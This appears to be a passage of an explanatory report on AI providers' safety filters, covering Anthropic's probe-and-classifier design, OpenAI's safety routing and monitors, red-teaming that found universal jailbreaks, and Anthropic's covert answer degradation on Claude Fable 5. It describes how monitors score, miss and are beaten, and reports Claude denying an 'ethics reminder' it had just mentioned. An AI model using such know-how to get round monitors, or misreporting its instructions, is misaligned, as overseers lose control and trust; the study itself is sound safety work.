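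If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any answer with a final score above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system blocks the answer.

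Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is another reason to have a second stage.

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal signals. The comparison on recorded exchanges can't establish this, since the people who wrote those attacks presumably weren't trying to fool a probe. Red-teaming of the complete system is better evidence.

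### What the new design achieved

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. They count a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack gets answers to at least six of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost, with the first design as 100 | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
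| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage would probably be higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the design was built to protect, because Sonnet is cheaper to run.

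The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the first design in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final design also refused slightly more than the two before it.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which could include some real attacks. They measured it in December 2025 by running the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. At these rates, out of a million exchanges, roughly 55,000 would reach the second stage and 500 would be refused.

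The evidence that the final design is harder to jailbreak is promising but limited. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and given participants sample questions with grading criteria.

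### What "no universal jailbreak" covers

Cunningham and colleagues claim that no participant found a single attack on the final design that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The attack behind the one high-risk vulnerability must have worked on six or seven. The paper also defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions in a subject, and by that definition the attack may well have been universal.

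Willison raised a similar objection to the 2025 programme, arguing that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. He has a good point, because an attacker can combine several partial jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by combining each participant's best results, and the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a combined result for the final design.

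The claim also covers only participants in the bounty programme. They found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table either, but according to a footnote in the paper, outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

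The tests used a small set of weapons questions, so they don't show how well the method would work against requests involving malware or fraud. They also don't measure protection against prompt injection, which matters more to the hospital administrator than questions about nerve agents do.

Alongside the classifiers, Anthropic pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, and outside contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. Anthropic also says it has prepared several ways to respond quickly when someone finds a weakness. These measures matter because a filter that takes an expert 30 hours to beat protects the public only if the provider learns of the weakness and fixes it.

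### What a blocked customer can do

By May 2025, Anthropic was inviting red-teamers to test the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It later used the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published guidance for customers whose requests they blocked.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells deployers that the filters target only CBRN weapons and should not affect general science and education. It lists some common causes of false positives, including encoded data, long codes that identify software versions, and complicated system prompts. These mistakes probably come from training the classifiers to block coded communication on any subject.

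A filter for weapons could therefore still block the hospital administrator. Malicious scripts often contain encoded text, which the filter might wrongly flag as an attempt to hide a question. Anthropic advises deployers to leave such text out where they can, but it may be the part she needs explained.

The other advice is more useful to the administrator. The software firm can switch to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different safeguards, or have its software automatically retry blocked requests on that model. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* gives the same advice to customers who often get refusals from Claude Opus 4.1. She would probably get her explanation, though from a less capable model.

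The firm can also report a mistake to Anthropic's support team or ask about an exemption for scientific or dual-use work. Anthropic checks by hand whether the applicant's organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. A university laboratory might well qualify, but a student working alone would have trouble meeting these criteria.

The response a deployer receives after a refusal now includes the policy area and an explanation. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the response contained the word "refusal" but neither of these details, so the deployer had to write its own message for the user.

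According to the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a firm that monitors only errors won't see refusals. After a refusal, its software has to remove or rephrase the message that caused it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the service will keep refusing, so one false positive could stop the administrator from asking anything else in that chat.

The response format in the guide includes no score or threshold, so a deployer can't tell a borderline case from a confident one the way it can with Mistral's filter. The guidance for Sonnet 4.5 includes no strictness setting either. Anthropic writes the rules, sets the threshold and grants the exemptions, so it is responsible for false positives in a way that Microsoft, whose filters are adjustable, is not.

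Anthropic can also make the filters much stricter for a new model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

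## OpenAI's routing of flagged requests to other models

OpenAI began switching models for safety reasons about nine months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 when its filters flag a request. The first conversations OpenAI moved to another model were about emotional distress rather than weapons or hacking.

ChatGPT already had a router, which OpenAI had recently added to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. Some users distrusted it before it had any safety role. The Decoder reported that some found the routing opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models.

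### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better.

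Bellan (2025) reports in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that the routing change followed several incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusional thinking. OpenAI was also facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI started testing model switching in the last weekend of September, and users of an older model, GPT-4o, reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

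Users objected to the secrecy and to the breadth of the trigger. The Decoder noted that Turley's description covered much more than acute distress. For example, a message about a grandparent's funeral is emotional, but the writer may be coping well. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), a user called lex-au reported that some prompts went to an undocumented model named `gpt-5-chat-safety`, and called OpenAI's explanations inconsistent. This is one user's analysis, but OpenAI's two statements do describe different triggers.

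Turley's offer to name the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, and someone in distress is unlikely to ask.

On 3 October, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the work, which involved more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. A better default model gives OpenAI less reason to route requests to another model, although the update presumably did little for people who had chosen GPT-4o.

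### Cybersecurity requests in Codex

In February 2026, just after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex programming tools, OpenAI began using routing to make the model's most dangerous skills harder to reach. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI wasn't certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

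OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before the company releases a model rated High. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework mentions a trusted access programme, which gives selected users more access than the general public, as one possible safeguard. OpenAI combined such a programme with a monitor that checks prompts, answers and tool use.

The monitor has two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity, with a threshold that catches at least 90% of such content. It passes the content it flags to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts it into categories.

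| Category | What it covers | How OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that someone could misuse | Help fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, scanning at scale, research into vulnerabilities | Help, but leave out the high-risk information |
| Harmful actions | Malware, stolen credentials or destruction on other people's systems | Refuse |

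The monitor acts on requests in the last two categories, for example by sending them to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. The hospital administrator's question about a suspicious script should count as low risk, because she wants an explanation and not a working attack. But OpenAI lists reverse engineering of malware among the uses for trusted access, so a request for a detailed analysis could fall into a category the monitor acts on.

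OpenAI tested the second stage on difficult examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The second stage caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were flagged correctly. It caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged, and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were flagged correctly.

OpenAI accepted these mistakes to catch more of the dangerous requests. The figures don't show how often the monitor is right about live traffic, where requests are easier to classify but real attacks are much rarer.

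### Notices, and the number of people wrongly flagged

Most users got no notice of the switch at first. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line program showed one, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other Codex products within days. In the discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Pro subscriber reported that Codex became slower and felt different on 12 February. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The switch later recurred even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI.

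A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity". This is a single complaint, but it fits OpenAI's own account of where the notices were missing.

OpenAI expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but did not say how many people it had wrongly flagged. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes dozens of false positives that users reported on the project's GitHub page. These users had been working on login systems, network protocols and web cookies, among other things, and one was only reorganising the code for an interface. The error rate can't be calculated from these reports, since some wrongly flagged users may never have noticed the switch.

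A false positive could also affect much more than one request, because OpenAI at first applied its checks to whole accounts. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead "in most cases". It also added a command for reporting mistakes and showed the responding model's name in request logs. By late April, according to Vaughan, repeated flags could still lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account.

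Deployers who use OpenAI's programming interface face a different penalty. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the service returns an error and may suspend access to the model, and it doesn't mention a substitute. If the deployer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. If it has, OpenAI can limit the suspension to the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the software firm had left out the identifiers, all of its customers could lose their assistant because of one hospital employee's requests. The firm can ask OpenAI's support team to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends.

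### Fewer restrictions for people who identify themselves

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users had access to the model's advanced capabilities by default, but those who often used the high-risk ones had to verify their identity to keep that access. Companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invite-only programme.

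Proof of identity doesn't show what someone intends to do, so OpenAI continues to monitor verified users and can remove them if they often seek help with harmful actions. It acknowledges that an attacker might pass the checks, that its verification supplier might make a mistake, and that banned users might return under new names.

In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders to two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits.

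| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Blue may help more with the work OpenAI recommends it for, such as analysing malware and checking patches, which the test didn't cover.

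Both tiers are open to approved individuals and organisations doing authorised work. OpenAI checks their identity, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors them and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September 2026, it has also required individual members to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. This is sensible, since a stolen Red account would give a criminal a model that completes 95% of such requests.

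Approval for Blue covers a particular person or service, project, model and product. Red requires a separate approval. The hospital administrator could apply for Blue herself, but her approval wouldn't cover the assistant she uses at work. The software firm would have to get its own project approved.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classifies Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

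At launch, the standard version of GPT-6 Astra would review code for security problems and write patches but decline to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI reserved advanced work for a small group of testers and planned to offer access through Daybreak Blue later. Astra users need approval before they can use the advanced capabilities, whereas logged-in GPT-5.3-Codex users started with them and verified their identity only if they used them often.

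Astra also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. *Path to Astra* doesn't explain how OpenAI decides which accounts those are, or whether their owners find out.

In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also claims in its safety overview for the model that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. *Path to Astra* warns that the safeguards will cause more friction than OpenAI ultimately intends, and may interrupt work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Both statements could be true, because the model can become more accurate while the checks around it become stricter.

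Some interruptions come from a second monitor, which checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns Astra's users that checks may slow, pause or stop their work, but doesn't mention switching them to another model.

### Tests of the safeguards

UK AISI tested the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor before release and developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. The jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the prohibited requests in a set from OpenAI, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request. On a live service, that many attempts would give OpenAI many chances to notice the account. OpenAI relies partly on this, arguing that people who succeed with a jailbreak still face detection and enforcement.

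OpenAI's red-teamers also spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks. They found six that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four. They averaged one complete jailbreak every 229 hours, a far slower rate than UK AISI's, though the two tests used different requests and standards of success. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups succeeded faster. In a further 2,151 hours, red-teamers found 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something but didn't.

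OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more work but that the findings did not justify delaying the release. The blogger thezvi replied in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that six complete jailbreaks imply many more, and that OpenAI was essentially relying on inconvenience to deter attackers. That seems a fair reading of the tests, although the tests did not include the account-level enforcement that OpenAI was counting on.

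In these tests, the monitor blocked flagged requests, but in the real product OpenAI could send them to GPT-5.2 instead. The results therefore don't show how much help an attacker could still get from GPT-5.2.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". UK AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

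This was a worse result for OpenAI than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the jailbreak took less time to develop and worked on more requests. But UK AISI had developed a stronger method of attack in the meantime, so the result doesn't prove that the safeguards had become weaker.

OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is a serious effort, but it doesn't show how long a skilled outsider would now need to find one.

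### Routing or refusing

Routing is most useful when a monitor raises many false alarms. On OpenAI's difficult test prompts, 63 of every 100 flagged requests were permissible. Refusing everything flagged would have turned those 63 away, while routing could still get them an answer. A programmer whose login code sets off the monitor would often prefer a weaker model's help to an error message.

The benefit is smaller if the second model also tends to refuse requests. Vaughan reports that GPT-5.2 was stricter about anything related to security, so some people may have waited longer and still been refused.

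GPT-5.2 completed seven of the 11 simulated network attacks that OpenAI used to test both models, while GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten. Routing an attacker to GPT-5.2 therefore reduces the help they can get, but a refusal would give them none. This makes routing a reasonable response to ambiguous requests but a poor one to clearly malicious requests, which OpenAI trains its models to refuse.

A silent switch could mislead researchers. If an independent tester ran the same 11 attacks through Codex and the monitor rerouted every one, the tester might record seven successes instead of ten and conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex was less dangerous than it is. An error message would at least have shown that the results were missing. Companies that must record which model wrote their code have a similar problem. Vaughan advises them to account for switches in their audit trails, since Codex records the change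 in its session files.

Paying customers have the simpler complaint that they chose one model and got another. Telling them about the switch doesn't give them the model they paid for, but it at least lets them object.

Security would be a weak justification for switching models without notice in February. Silence could help because attackers learn less from a defence that gives no sign of having acted, but the Pro subscriber found the substitute model's name in the logs, and a capable attacker could have done the same. The missing notices mainly hid the switch from people who had no reason to look.

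Routing is easier to justify when someone is in distress, because a refusal could leave that person with no help. A warning that the system had flagged the conversation might make things worse, but a small label could name the model without explaining the switch.

OpenAI could let programmers choose between routing and refusing. An option to pause instead of switching models, like the one in Anthropic's apps, would be useful in Codex, where a weaker model could write code for hours during an unsupervised task before anyone reads the notice.

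## Claude safeguards that users could not see

Anthropic has sometimes changed what Claude reads, or how well it answers, without telling users. In early cases, it added short texts to conversations. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that the model would also give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building AI, without telling the users who made them. Within two days, it gave up on hiding this from users.

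### Text added to conversations

After Anthropic flagged their accounts, some customers using Claude through the API reported that their prompts contained a safety instruction they had not written. They inferred this from Claude's output, which is weak evidence because a model asked about its prompt can invent a plausible instruction and repeat it when asked again.

Anthropic has confirmed that it can do something similar. Its August 2025 post on safeguards describes "response steering", which means adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier suspects misuse. Its user-safety page mentions the stricter filters for repeat violators but not added text. The customers' account is therefore plausible, but these pages don't confirm the wording they reported or the link to flagged accounts.

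The evidence for the Claude app is firmer. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the instructions the company gives Claude there. In the version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, Anthropic tells the model that the company may send it reminders or warnings, either because a message has triggered a classifier or because some other condition applies. The prompt lists six, including `cyber_warning`, `ethics_reminder` and `long_conversation_reminder`, but does not give their wording.

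Under the same prompt, Claude must not explain malicious code, even to someone who seems to have a good reason for asking. If the hospital administrator pasted her suspicious script into the app and Claude refused to explain it because of this rule, she could look the rule up, whereas she could find only the name of a cyber warning that led to the same refusal.

*The first rule of ethics reminders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how hard it is to learn about these texts from Claude's output. The author sent Claude harmless messages, and Claude commented in its displayed reasoning that an "ethics reminder" seemed to have been triggered. Claude then denied that any such reminder existed. The author found the comment telling because nobody had yet asked about reminders. But the published prompt for Opus 4.7 contains the name "ethics reminder", so Claude could have mentioned one without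 having received it.

The author acknowledged that Claude might have made everything up. The post's stronger evidence is that later test messages triggered a switch from Opus 4.7 to an older model, Sonnet 4. The software around the model makes such a switch, so Claude can't have invented it. The switch suggests that a filter acted, but the author's theory that Anthropic had flagged the account remains a guess.

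The long-conversation reminder of 2025 has a different purpose. Anthropic says it adds the reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. The system prompt is at the start of the conversation, so after a hundred messages a lot of text separates it from the answer Claude is writing. Repeating some instructions at the end should give them more influence.

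The copies of the reminder that users have posted contain instructions for Claude to look after people's wellbeing, skip flattery and avoid emojis. The line about wellbeing closely matches one in the published system prompt. This match makes the copies believable but doesn't prove they are genuine, since Claude could have repeated that line from its system prompt.

Adding the reminder to the user's message also lets anyone fake one. Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, which helps it reject fakes that do. The rule does not help Claude spot a fake that would make it stricter. Someone could plant such a warning in the administrator's suspicious email to discourage Claude from explaining the script.

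In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald complains that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a critic mid-conversation. He argues that safety mechanisms should stay invisible because users who notice them feel watched. But hiding the reminder would not have restored Claude's earlier tone, and users would have had even less idea why it had changed.

### Fable 5's launch restrictions

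Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with four new restrictions and offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners.

| Subject of the request | Why Anthropic restricted it | What Fable 5 did at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice |
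| Biology and chemistry | It could help well-resourced groups with dangerous research | Fell back to Opus 4.8, with a notice |
| Distillation, or extracting a model's abilities to train another | Rivals could release similar models without safeguards | Fell back to Opus 4.8, with a notice |
| Building frontier (most advanced) language models | It could speed up developers with weaker safeguards | Gave a weaker answer, without a notice |

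The notices applied to Anthropic's apps, because API customers had no fallback by default. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, some other Claude products fall back automatically and customers cannot change this, though the software records each fallback.

Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned the visible filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

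Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back, at least for now. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons, and the company was no longer sure this was enough. It cited a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for designing gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

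Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The average is less than 5%, but the rate also varies widely between kinds of work. Anthropic tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. In 20.9% of its attempts, Fable 5 triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 then finished the task.

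| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

On this test, Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 scored only 1.6 points higher, so the safeguards removed about 70% of the improvement. They had almost no effect on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, where Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

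In Anthropic's launch tests, with fallback turned off and the cybersecurity filter blocking flagged requests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the filter. In a separate bug bounty, people spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although UK AISI made progress towards one during a brief test.

### How the hidden limits worked

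*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original description of the hidden limits, which Anthropic later removed from the system card. The limits covered requests such as how to build the systems that train large models or how to design AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness, and the description gave three examples of the methods it would use.

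The first was prompt modification, in which software changes the text that the model reads. It might, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general. This is close to response steering, which Anthropic had presented as a way to prevent harmful output, but the purpose here was to make the answer less useful.

The second was a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activity. The probe in Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers only reads the numbers that Claude computes while processing text, whereas a steering vector alters them:

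new numbers = old numbers + α × v

Here v is a vector, a list of numbers associated with some trait, and α sets how strongly to push the model towards that trait. A common way to find v is to run the model on examples with and without the trait, then subtract the model's average internal values without the trait from those with it. A vector for vagueness could make answers less specific without adding anything to the prompt.

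The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, makes small changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. One common version leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, engineers need to train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A provider can keep such an add-on ready and apply it only to flagged requests.

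A user might discover a modified prompt if Claude repeated part of it. The other two methods add no text, so asking Claude about its instructions would reveal nothing.

Weakening a model in a controlled way also proved difficult. Anthropic reports in the revised card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. The company treated these failures as possible signs of distress and found that the launched version did not increase such signs. That finding concerns the model's welfare, so it doesn't show how much worse the answers became.

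Some news reports confused the hidden limits with fallback. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 would switch to a less capable model when someone used it to build AI. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made the same mistake. The original card ruled out such a switch. A secret switch would have been easier to detect, because a user could have found the other model's name in a log, as one of OpenAI's Codex customers did. With the hidden limits, a log could correctly name Fable 5 and still show nothing wrong.

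Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have noticed a large effect. The limits would have affected roughly 30% or more of their requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

### What the critics objected to

Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion" and describing Anthropic as "anti-science". According to Understanding AI, he also argued that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". "Misaligned" usually describes a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Fable 5 was doing what Anthropic intended, so Lambert was judging it by whether it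 served the user honestly.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was more concerned about the damage to AI safety as a cause. He wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic's rule gave critics grounds for this suspicion because it might slow a dangerous race but also protected the company from competitors. Outsiders could not check which requests the rule affected, so they could not tell whether it was a narrow safety measure or a commercial one.

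Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. He proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for frontier work, while everyone else could. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was.

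Howard's point about the imbalance is persuasive, but his proposal wouldn't necessarily stop progress. A rival could use the leading model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. It would also be hard to verify that the leading lab was keeping its promise.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that a model could become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project. Anthropic said the limits targeted only frontier language models and would not affect the vast majority of coding work, so they should not have applied to most medical projects. But a researcher who received a poor answer could not have known whether the limits were the cause.

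The limits were also hard to reconcile with a statement Anthropic had made less than two months earlier. Responding to complaints that Claude's coding tools had got worse, the company traced the problem to three product changes and added, "We never intentionally degrade our models." With the hidden limits, Anthropic did intentionally degrade its models for some requests, though it may have meant the earlier statement to apply only to ordinary service.

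### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests about frontier language models would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for a refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

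The reversal addressed Lambert's complaint about notice but not Howard's about unequal access. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change at the front. In the new description, it dropped the 0.03% estimate and said only that the filters should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

A spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez another reason for keeping the restriction: the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up. This aim is narrower than the one in the system card, which was to avoid speeding up AI development in general. It is also hard to achieve with a request filter, because an engineer in an allied country and one working for an adversary might ask the same question about a chip.

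In its statement, Anthropic did not offer to identify the answers it had already weakened. Anyone who had asked Fable 5 in its first days about training a model therefore had reason to doubt the answer, even if the limits had not affected it.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one takes longer to make robust enough. By its account, a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

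The reasoning for withholding notices is sound, though limited. An attacker who sees a notice knows that a filter has acted and can revise the request until the notices stop. The provider can respond by making the filter stricter, so that it also catches requests similar to the ones it is meant to stop, but some of those will be harmless. Without notices, the attacker learns less from each attempt, so the filter doesn't need to be as strict.

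After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. The warning fits its argument, but Anthropic published no error rates for the hidden and visible versions, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

The harm a filter does also depends on how serious each mistake is. Suppose a hidden filter wrongly flags 50 requests in a million and a visible one wrongly flags 500. Users are still better off with the visible filter if each of its mistakes does less than a tenth as much harm. An engineer might lose an eight-hour working day looking for a fault in her own code because Fable 5 had given her a deliberately poor answer. A tenth of that day is 48 minutes. With a visible fallback, she would know at once that Opus 4.8 had answered and could rephrase the question or ask another model, which would usually take much less time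 than that.

Hiding the limits would also have been least effective against the organisations that worried Anthropic most. A large AI lab can test Fable 5 on problems the lab has already solved and compare the model's results on restricted and unrestricted subjects. A student or small research group would find this much harder. Anthropic had also already disclosed in the system card that the limits existed, so serious competitors knew what to look for.

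Anthropic deserves some credit for that disclosure, since critics found the policy by reading the card. A company that weakened its model without disclosing it might have avoided the criticism. If the backlash leads other companies to stay silent, users will know less about hidden safeguards than they did in this case.

It is also hard to see why this category needed secrecy when the cybersecurity and biology filters, which covered more immediate dangers, were visible from the start. Anthropic had been improving its safeguards for months before the launch and may have had less time for this one. But it announced a visible replacement the day after the launch, which suggests that secrecy saved little time, unless the replacement was much less accurate.

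### What users and evaluators lose

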